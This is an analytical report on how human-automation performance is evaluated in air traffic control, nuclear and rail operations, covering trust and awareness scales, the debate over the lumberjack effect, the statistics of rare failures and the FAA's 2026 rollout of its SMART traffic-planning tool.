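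The choice of scale can also change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four, students with three tasks trusted the automation more on Jian's scale than students with two, but Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another, a harder tracking task lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looks at how researchers have adapted Jian's scale, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. The NASA team that took trust ratings from retired controllers had shortened and reworded Jian's scale.

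Even if an evaluator settles on one trust scale, its scores are a weak guide to who will use the tool. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, collected the correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it, and found that the average was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use did. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, report a similar gap between trust ratings and behavior in a driving simulator.

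This may not contradict Muir and Moray, who found a strong correlation in the pasteurisation plant, because their operators rated their trust repeatedly as the machinery changed. A fall from 8 to 4 in one person's ratings is informative, but the difference between one person's 8 and another's 6 may reflect only how they use the scale. If trust is a yes-or-no decision, as European controllers described it to EUROCONTROL, differences in trust among people who have already decided to use the tool should not affect their use. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists other influences on use, including the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and experience with the automation.

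In a 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues, false alarms lowered trust, and lower trust went with less compliance (acting on alerts), but trust did not explain reliance (taking no action when there is no alert). Reliance is the greater worry with a conflict predictor, because the controller gets no alert when the tool misses a conflict.

### What a score can support

Comparing two designs is the best use of these scores. The same controllers work similar traffic with each design and answer the same instrument, so each controller's habits in using the scale largely cancel out. Suppose a new display raises awareness scores by one standard deviation. About ten controllers are enough to detect that. Now suppose that awareness causes better performance at the strength of the average correlation. Performance would then rise by 0.26 of a standard deviation, and detecting it would take about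 120 controllers. (Both figures assume a 5 per cent significance level, an 80 per cent chance of success, and a correlation of 0.5 between a controller's results with the two displays.)

This explains much of the appeal of awareness scores, which give clear results in affordable studies. It also shows how much evaluators assume when they treat better awareness as a sign of better performance. The plausible range of correlations between the two extends below zero, so a display could improve awareness and make performance slightly worse.

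Whether or not scores predict performance, they can also help designers find problems. If controllers handle the traffic well but half of them can't say which aircraft the tool has already dealt with, the designers know what to fix. Answers to individual questions are more useful for this than the total score.

Workload, awareness and trust scores cannot show that a system is safe. Their correlations with performance come mostly from simulators and ordinary measures of task performance, and none links a SAGAT score of 85 per cent, or a NASA-TLX score of 40, to a number of losses of separation per year. There is also no known level of trust above which a control centre has few accidents. A validation team that used any of these scores to set a pass mark for safety would be guessing.

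### A test both sides could accept

The two camps disagree about whether scores add anything to what an evaluator can learn by watching operators. An experiment could settle this, but existing studies are poorly suited to it. Most are small, many report only the statistically significant correlations, and they usually measure scores and performance in the same session, so a controller who has just done badly may rate everything worse.

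A better study would use about 120 working controllers and a dozen versions of a conflict predictor, differing in alert threshold and display. In the first session the tool would work properly. Researchers would collect ratings of workload and trust, answers to SAGAT awareness questions, and behaviour such as how long controllers went between checks of aircraft pairs without an alert. Some weeks later the same controllers would handle heavier traffic, and the tool would miss one conflict without warning. The outcome would be whether each controller resolved that conflict in time. Only the first miss would count, since people watch more closely after a failure.

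Before the second session, the researchers would publish two sets of predictions for it, one based only on the tool's reliability and the controllers' recorded behaviour, and one that also used the workload, awareness and trust scores. To check that the results hold for new designs, they would fit the model behind each set on some versions of the tool and test it on the rest. If the scores improved the predictions, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would have the evidence they need for their position. If they didn't, evaluators could follow Dekker and Hollnagel's advice and drop most of the questionnaires.

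Even this study would compare only a dozen versions, and a correlation across so few would need to exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance. The FAA, EUROCONTROL and others could provide larger samples from the simulations they run anyway, if they used the same instruments each time and published every correlation, including those near zero.

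## Do laboratory findings about automation failure hold for licensed crews?

Most experiments on automation failure have tested students. The Berlin students who accepted a false diagnosis learned the spacecraft simulation for the experiment. A reactor crew, by contrast, has years of training and works as a team. Researchers disagree about whether highly automated tools leave these crews as badly prepared for a failure as they leave students. The answer affects how much automation a regulator should accept.

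### The lumberjack finding

More automation is expected to improve routine work but make people perform worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving two conditions different ranks only if they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, for each experiment and averaged the results. If an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance improves significantly at each step, tau is 1. If only the highest degree differs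 from the other two, tau is 0.82, and if no difference is significant, tau is 0.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on other tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
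| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine work is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is less well supported, since five of the nine experiments found it, three found little or nothing and one found the reverse. The averages also don't measure the size of the harm, because two extra seconds and two extra minutes both give a tau of −1 if the difference is significant. For the awareness figure, the team counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

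Onnasch and colleagues thought the most important step was from tools that analyse information to tools that choose or carry out actions. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, so they advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. The advice may be right, but it needs support from other laboratories.

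Only three of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested experts on realistic simulations, and only one of those measured performance after a failure. In that experiment, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had 20 experienced air traffic controllers use a tool for detecting conflicts. When the tool was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so the meta-analysis scored it as zero. As of 2014, almost all the evidence that more automation makes failures worse came from people new to the task.

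### Eight crews at Halden

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the prediction on licensed nuclear crews, using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden simulator. Eight crews of three followed procedures with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

Each run began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The right response was to close a block valve on the same line. A disturbance such as a leak, and then an automatic reactor shutdown at the end, brought the relief system into use again. Crews that had not closed the block valve faced the same problem each time, with falling temperature and a loss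 of coolant.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews handled the failure no worse with more automation, and their workload did not change significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

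They were already moving towards this view in 2018, when they gave a talk called *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that covered three other studies of nuclear operations. In one from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power while operators stepped in only when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected harm had not occurred. In another study, from 1998, they tried to confirm how automated six realistic scenarios were by counting the activity of controllers, interlocks and automatic programs. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. This makes it hard to apply the lumberjack effect to a real plant, where an operator deals with dozens of automatic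 functions at once.

The remaining study, at a French simulator, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the talk's summary table lists the participants as licensed operators but an earlier slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone. The reported statistics also imply that there were only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning ask in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictive value they consider questionable.

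### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Two of Wickens's three co-authors had worked on the meta-analysis. They praised the attempt to test real operators but raised five objections to Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

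The Halden experiment seems to have tested a mild form of automation failure, in which the support tool halts instead of continuing wrongly. The procedure system stopped partway, and the crew had to work out why and take over. This is close to the situation described by the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when a tool stops working or gives bad advice. The most important objection is that the plant failed and the tool did not, and a tool that keeps working while it helps a crew manage faults might well help more as its degree of automation rises. This is a fair point about wrong advice, which the Halden crews never received.

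The study also did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show whether the higher degrees of automation helped these crews while everything worked. A full test of the lumberjack effect needs that measure because the effect is a trade-off. If the higher degrees of automation helped very little, the crews had little to lose when the system stopped.

The third objection is to the awareness measure. After each run, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure is well validated for process control. They said the questionnaire was a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking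 measure, which had correlated moderately with a method similar to SAGAT. But that correlation supports the eye-tracking measure, and the questionnaire would need its own evidence. Endsley added that operators answered after the run, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty from being out of the loop, that is, having lost touch with what the automation was doing, and both effects were clearly significant. Jamieson and Skraaning put little weight on these ratings because operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system. Shayne Loft, who studies automation at the University of Western Australia, thinks experts' ratings deserve more weight because experienced people can often tell that a way of working would fail under greater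 pressure, even if they coped this time. Each side trusts the questionnaire that supports its view, but both questionnaires record individual operators' opinions, and neither shows how fast a crew would shut the valve in a harder scenario.

The last objection is that eight crews are too few. Suppose each crew works once with little automation and once with a lot, and the evaluator records how much longer the crew takes to respond with a lot. If these differences vary between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the average of eight has a standard error of 60 ÷ √8, or about 21 seconds. The average must be about 2.4 standard errors, or 50 seconds, from zero to be significant. A true slowdown of 50 seconds would produce a significant result only about half the time. The true slowdown has to be about 70 seconds, or roughly 1.2 standard deviations, for an 80 per cent chance of a significant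 result.

Laboratory effects in psychology are rarely that large. A true slowdown of 30 seconds could matter a great deal to a crew with five minutes to act, but an experiment with eight crews would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take 34 crews. The awareness and opinion scores could reach significance more easily than the crews' performance because the researchers analysed them by individual operator, and the published statistics imply about 22 operators.

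Jamieson and Skraaning answered that calculating power after a study is a questionable practice. They also reanalysed a larger set of data, with two more scenarios from the same series, and calculated a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect. They still found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This strengthens their case against a large effect. But the 94 per cent figure is for an effect of a particular size, and the extra scenarios make the results more reliable only for the crews who took part, without showing how other crews would behave.

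Loft suggested using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect" and can therefore provide evidence for no effect. That is a good idea for larger studies, but this one had too few crews for it to help. Even if the eight crews had shown an average difference of exactly zero, the Bayes factor under the usual default assumptions would have been about 3, which Loft calls weak evidence.

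### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to question the term "automation failure" itself. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, they distinguished three kinds of failure. A controller's conflict predictor can illustrate all three. In an elementary failure, the predictor crashes or a programming error stops it raising alerts. In a systemic failure, it works as designed but uses an outdated flight plan. In a human-automation interaction breakdown, it changes to a mode that its display doesn't show, and the controller misinterprets the lack of alerts. They placed mistakes caused by poor training or excessive workload in a separate group.

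They argued that most experiments stage only elementary failures, such as a sudden loss of the tool. If systemic failures also count as automation failures, the Halden valve case is one, because the valve stopped the procedure system even though the system itself had no fault.

The journal invited responses and published fifteen commentaries in 2024. Endsley rejected Skraaning and Jamieson's conclusions about the lumberjack effect but agreed with them about the valve, which she thought was representative of many real failures. She repeated the other four objections and added one about surprise. All four scenarios involved a stuck relief valve, so after the first run the crews probably expected another. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that many crews had not found the remedy, and that some found it late or failed to reuse it. That shows the problem stayed hard, but a crew that expects a fault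 may still not know how to fix it. Only the first run tested unsuspecting crews, and with eight crews and four degrees of automation, that is about two crews per degree.

Endsley also cited Valerie Gawron's list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and judged that 58 per cent involved operators who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These cases are good evidence that experienced professionals can lose track of an automated system. They can't show that this happens more often as the degree of automation rises, because the list leaves out flights on which crews recovered, and there is no count of flights at each degree of automation.

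Much of the dispute is about what kind of claim the lumberjack effect is. Endsley treats it as a claim about probability, so a few experiments that fail to find the effect, especially small ones, do not refute it. Two other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cited against the effect had only six participants and three participants per condition, and Endsley pointed out that their results leaned in the direction the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model predicts harm from automation in general, without listing exceptions, and that its supporters should either demonstrate the harm in realistic settings or revise the model. Both positions are reasonable, but a claim about probability can be tested only if someone states how much the probability rises. The meta-analysis does not give that number because it converted every result to ranks.

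Endsley's best criticism of the new classification was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. One experiment described in Cooke's commentary suggests that they sometimes do. Teams of three controlled a simulated drone and took reconnaissance photographs. In some missions, part of a display failed, and team members worked around it by telling each other what they needed to know. In others, a teammate they believed was an artificial agent misunderstood them. The only teams that overcame this repeated their requests until the agent complied, while many gave up and missed the photograph. Some participants assumed the mistake was their own because they expected the machine to be right. The two failures differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference mattered. But an evaluator who tested only the display failure would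 have overestimated these teams' resilience.

Other commentators examined the kinds of failure that researchers simulate. Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and classified 93 failures. Only two were systemic, and most were interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered an unexpected mode. The sudden loss of a tool is therefore less dominant in driving research than Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested. Loft criticised experiments, including his own, for scattering failures at random, which leaves participants nothing to learn except how often the tool fails. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen people learn the circumstances in which a tool is unreliable and anticipate its errors, as the British controllers do when they weed out spurious conflicts.

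Randall Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human factors specialists should worry less about classifying failures and more about whether the interface shows what the automation is doing. This is sound advice for designers, but evaluators still have to choose which failures to stage. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson noted that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual staged failures as representative. They also conceded that they lacked evidence that their categories of failure affect people differently, and said they were running experiments at Halden on systemic failures to look for it.

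### Between the laboratory and the control room

Some studies combine some of the laboratory's control with some of the realism of work. In 2025, Vanessa Bowden and colleagues at the University of Western Australia had 192 people detect conflicts in simulated air traffic. A lower-degree tool highlighted conflicts and near-misses for the person to resolve, while a higher-degree tool resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed only once for each person, so no one had seen it fail before.

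| Tools provided | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the higher-degree tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-degree only | Higher-degree | (baseline) |
| Both | Higher-degree only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Lower-degree only | Lower-degree | 42 points more |

People who had both tools noticed the failure of the higher-degree tool 23.6 seconds sooner if the highlighting still worked. The bottom row does not fit the lumberjack effect well, because the people who missed most had the lower degree of automation. They seem to have looked only at the aircraft the tool highlighted, so they missed conflicts it failed to highlight. With about 48 people in each group, chance could easily explain differences of 8 or 15 points, but not one of 42 points.

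This result fits the distinction between compliance and reliance. A tool that flags conflicts encourages people to rely on the absence of an alert to mean there is no conflict, even if the tool does little else. In the same field, Griffiths and colleagues had found that people were slower to resolve a missed conflict when their tool did more of the task. The two findings are compatible if a lower-degree tool affects whether people notice a failure, and a higher-degree tool affects how quickly they recover once they have to act. An evaluator would need to record both detection and recovery time.

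Rail signalling has expert operators and automation that has been in service for decades. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They controlled the same simulated traffic at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every train's route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed routes unless the signaller changed them. At the highest level, software set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a station platform, and the signallers had to route trains around it for the next 15 minutes.

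| Automation | Workload before closure (1 to 9) | Workload after closure | Performance over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Medium | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| High | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

These experts gained from automation in routine work, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Their workload also rose most sharply after the closure when they had the most automation, although it was still the lowest of the three conditions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers had to re-engage with the traffic. With high automation, the signallers also used electronic reminders, which block a section of track, much more often to stop the software from sending trains the wrong way.

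The study can't show whether disruption hurt performance more under high automation, because the simulator gave a single score for all 30 minutes, and a strong first half could hide a poor second one. A researcher also announced the platform closure, so the signallers didn't have to notice it themselves. As with the Halden valve, it is unclear whether the closure counts as an automation failure. The software didn't break, but its rules couldn't handle a closed platform reliably, and the signallers had to take over part of its work.

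The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied when students can stand in for operators. Trained operators are hard to recruit, and Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) point out in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* that small samples prevent researchers from drawing firm conclusions. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) describe in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* how the NRC and the University of Central Florida trained students to act as reactor operators on a simplified simulator. The students checked readings, watched for changes and carried out control actions. Watching for changes was the hardest task and produced the highest workload in every session.

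The NRC then tested former licensed operators on a full-scope simulator, with a former operator from the research team leading the crew to keep the sessions comparable. Hughes and colleagues regard the results as further validation of the student findings. In a later reanalysis, the NRC found that both students and operators rated their workload lower than the physiological measures indicated. In a South Korean experiment with a simplified plant simulator, 16 nuclear engineering students nearly matched the accuracy of real operators over four rounds of practice.

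Students can probably replace operators for comparing displays or ranking routine tasks by difficulty, but they are much less suitable for studying automation failure. The NRC team chose tasks that depend on following rules and practised skills, because students lack the knowledge to reason about a plant. A crew needs that knowledge when its procedure system stops for no obvious reason. In a commentary on automation failure, Jing Xing and Niav Hughes Green of the NRC also wrote that simple laboratory experiments generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control.

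Watkins, Grasso and colleagues have since examined automation directly in the same simulator programme. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* compared a system that acts once the operator consents with one that acts unless the operator objects. The second system, which is more highly automated, sped up responses on some tasks. But it did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios it made participants feel more rushed, perhaps because they had to decide whether to object before the system acted. Even the routine benefits of automation described by the lumberjack effect therefore depend on the task and on how the operator and the tool divide it.

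### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have licensed crews use two versions of a procedure system on full-scope simulators. One version would display each step and check its conditions. The other would also choose and carry out the next step, crossing the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues thought most important. Crews would train until their performance stopped improving, then work through an ordinary scenario to provide the measure of routine performance that was missing at Halden.

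In the next scenario, the evaluator would ask the crew about the current state of the plant, for example whether a particular valve was open. Shortly afterwards, a fault would occur without warning. For half the crews with each version, a valve would stick and the system would halt. For the other half, the system would wrongly report that the valve had closed, and move on. Wickens and colleagues would accept the second fault as a failure of the tool, and Skraaning and Jamieson would accept both as automation failures. The main measure would be the time each crew took to put the plant right, with crews that never did so counted as having run out of time.

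Only the first failure surprises a crew, so each crew could provide only one result, and each version would have to be tested on different crews. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a slowdown of half a standard deviation requires about 64 crews per version, or 128 in all. At five or six crews per plant, that is more than 20 plants. Researchers could not recruit that many crews to a research simulator, but licensed crews already train regularly on their own plants' simulators, and the NRC collects results from such sessions. Plants could include the scenario in ordinary training if they agreed on the procedure software and the scoring.

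Researchers could also give simplified versions of the scenarios to several hundred students, who are easy to recruit, so the number of crews would limit the comparison. If more automation slowed both groups by similar amounts, laboratory findings about failure would deserve more weight in control-room design. If it slowed only the students, the result would support Jamieson and Skraaning's view of complex work. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how long a delay the plant could tolerate, so that they could test whether any slowdown among crews was shorter than that. With 128 crews and a standard deviation of 60 seconds in response times, they could estimate the slowdown to within about 20 seconds. That would be enough to rule out a dangerous delay if crews had a minute to spare, but not if they had 10 seconds.

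The hardest part of testing licensed crews might be keeping the fault secret. Crews at a plant talk to each other, so the second crew through the simulator would probably have heard about the valve failure. Each plant would have to test all its crews within a few days or stage the failure in a different valve each time.

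## How much evidence a tool needs before it enters service

Even an experiment with 128 licensed crews could not show that a serious failure will happen less than once in 10,000 uses. Specialists therefore disagree about whether trials can clear a tool for service or whether the evidence has to come mainly from monitored use. The NRC puts most weight on trials, since a new control room has to pass integrated system validation before it opens. IFATCA reports that controllers often discover a tool's faults only after it enters service, which supports relying on monitored use. In autumn 2026 the US Congress took up a version of this dispute over SMART, the FAA's AI tool for planning traffic.

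### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a crew and its tool fail in a share p of trials. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches 3. After n trials without a failure, then, at the 95 per cent confidence level,

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If eight crews each complete four scenarios, for a total of 32 trials, and none fails, the true failure rate could still be about 9 per cent, or one emergency in eleven.

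Even 9 per cent is too favourable, because four runs by one crew are not independent. A crew that communicates badly will probably do so in every scenario. If each crew always succeeded or always failed, its four runs would count as one, and eight clean records would leave a rate as high as 31 per cent. For cases in between, evaluators can use a standard correction:

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (trials per crew − 1) × correlation between a crew's trials]

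With a correlation of 0.5, the 32 trials are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the limit is 21 per cent. Increasing the scenarios per crew from four to 20 would lower it only to 18 per cent, while doubling the number of crews would lower it to 11 per cent. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from the European research project SafeTeam, advises evaluators to have participants carry out enough repetitions. That is good advice for measuring an average response time, but recruiting more crews is better for measuring rare failures.

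The number of independent trials needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

With 32 trials in each experiment, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 94 experiments without a single failure.

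### Getting more from few trials

Evaluators can avoid most of these trials by staging the hard cases. Suppose they want to show that a controller and a conflict predictor together miss fewer than 1 conflict in 20,000. Testing the pair directly would take 60,000 conflicts. But engineers can run the predictor alone on recorded traffic, and might find that it misses 1 conflict in 2,000. The evaluators then need to show only that controllers catch at least nine in ten of the conflicts the predictor misses, which takes about 30 staged misses.

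The saving depends on the staged misses resembling the real ones. If the predictor tends to miss conflicts that controllers also find hard to see, easier staged cases will make the predictor and controller together look better than they are. It is safest to stage conflicts that the predictor did miss in the recordings. Each controller can be surprised only once, so the test needs 30 controllers. Evaluators can stage only the failures they have thought of. Boeing's designers had considered a failure of MCAS but not the alarms that would accompany it.

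Comparing the new tool with the old system makes the standard easier to agree on, because a regulator can ask whether the new one is at least as good. The comparison still needs many trials when failures are rare. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 2,300 trials with each system. Comparison works much better for tasks that both systems perform every day. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a tool that finds alternative routes for departing flights in bad weather. Over four years of live use in Texas, the tool predicted departure times more accurately than the FAA's existing traffic flow system at every airport evaluated.

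Developers can also run a tool on live traffic and record its advice while staff work as before. This needs no simulator time and exposes the tool to real storms, closures and bad data. It can't measure joint performance, because staff don't see the advice. Advice that nobody followed is also hard to judge. If an aircraft flies its original route, the evaluator has to estimate how long the suggested route would have taken. If the tool predicts a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft for another reason, the evaluator has to work out whether the conflict would have happened.

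The next step is to let a few sites act on the advice. Suppose a tool gives 200 pieces of advice at one site and none does harm. The rate of harm could still be 1.5 per cent. At that rate, extending the tool to five such sites for the same period could produce about 15 harmful pieces of advice, and going straight to 50 sites could produce about 150. A staged release limits the damage while the failure rate is still uncertain, if somebody decides beforehand what result would stop it. People who can expand a release whenever the figures look good will approve more poor tools than people who wait for a fixed date.

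Once a tool is in service, its use provides far more cases than any simulator. But a count of failures is useful only if failures leave a record. Radar shows when two aircraft come too close, but a poor suggestion that a reviewer accepted may look just like a good one. Software updates also limit the evidence. If a tool gives 400 pieces of advice a month and changes every month, no single version is used enough to show a failure rate below about 0.75 per cent. Developers who argue that an update was too small to matter need evidence for that claim.

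How much to learn about a tool after it enters service should depend mostly on how much harm a failure could do. If the worst likely result is a late flight, monitored use is a reasonable way to find out how well the tool works. If a failure could cause a collision or damage a reactor, evaluators have to test the tool with staged failures before it enters service, because the evaluation is meant to prevent even the first real one. Monitoring can then check whether the assumptions behind those tests were right.

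### Guidance for AI tools

Barry Kirwan, who helped adapt human error estimation to air traffic control, argues that aviation should prepare for AI before it arrives. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), he recalls that a spate of accidents linked to automation followed when airlines replaced cockpit dials with screens. Aviation developed its human factors rules over decades of incidents and experience, and Kirwan doubts that this method can keep pace with AI.

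Kirwan proposes a list of 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to the readiness of the organisation. The list covers more than a regulator normally would, including staff competence and well-being, because these affect whether people detect the AI's errors. Kirwan tried it on three prototypes. One directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, and another helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather closes an airport. The third takes over repetitive tasks from a tower controller, who can veto its actions.

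These trials suggested that design teams at different stages could use the list and would accept it, but they aren't evidence that tools designed this way fail less often. A team could satisfy every requirement about displaying the AI's reasons and still find that controllers stop reading those reasons after six months.

The FAA funded *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025). Nadine Sarter, who has criticised validation that comes too late to change a design, is one of its seven contributors. The guidance concentrates on the design of decision support tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. It covers air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance, and is written for both the programme managers who buy such tools and the developers who build them. SMART recommends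 plans to traffic flow managers, so it falls well within this scope.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI tools into six levels. Level 1A covers machine learning support already in use, and level 1B covers assistants that support human thinking. At 2A the AI carries out tasks on request, and at 2B it can also take the initiative and negotiate with people. At 3A it runs the operation while a person oversees it, and at 3B nobody can intervene. Kirwan places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, since today's cockpits contain nothing like a 2B agent. SMART seems to belong at 1B, because it makes recommendations for people to review.

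EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning combines trials with monitored use. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. Applicants must also decide which data to record in service, set target values and thresholds, and look for signs that safety margins are shrinking. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its work on trustworthy AI into formal specifications for levels 1 and 2, and it took comments until February 2026. Under its approach, applicants plan the monitoring before launch, a step that lawmakers could not find in the case of SMART.

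### SMART's ninety days

Air Space Intelligence, a software company, supplies SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an FAA certification adviser promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Limited use began around Washington on 21 September. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the agency then added the en route centres at Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation, the FAA extended the tool to all 22 en route centres.

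Along with the extension, the FAA announced that it had rerouted 180 flights with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight, AVweb reports. That is fewer than four reroutes a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying time. Some flights may have lost time despite the average saving, and a new route that helps one aircraft may delay others. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1 in 60, and higher if the same few storms led to many of the reroutes.

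The FAA defends SMART mainly on the grounds that it can't direct an aircraft. Specialists in Washington review its suggestions and forward them to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer alongside the agency's existing systems. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that officials also say phased testing, staff training and assessments came before its national extension.

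Lawmakers, nearly all of them House Democrats, disputed much of this in a letter of 9 October (members of the U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. Several sources had told them that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They asked the FAA to pause SMART and to explain which metrics it would use to judge whether the 90 days had been a success, whether staff could override the advice, and how the agency recorded overrides. They also asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, a White House category that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training.

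Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and why it had started in congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler. Their letter set no deadline for the audit.

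Some of the criticism was weak. Davis reports that SMART uses predictive AI, which can predict badly but isn't the generative kind known for inventing facts, as the lawmakers feared when they warned that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. In another letter on 24 November, 24 House Democrats mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the extension. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that the FAA has blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, wanted the FAA to show through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing that the tool was safe and reliable. No trial before launch could have shown that it was safe from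 rare failures. The questions about metrics and overrides were much stronger, because the FAA could have answered them before the first flight.

The November letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. If the reports are true, the case for learning in service is weaker, because it depends on staff reporting what goes wrong.

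FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating SMART with airlines, to help them choose better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said the agency had expanded the tool because aviation companies and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. But airline planners choosing routes and FAA staff reviewing suggestions do different jobs, so evidence about one group is of little use for judging how well the other works with the tool.

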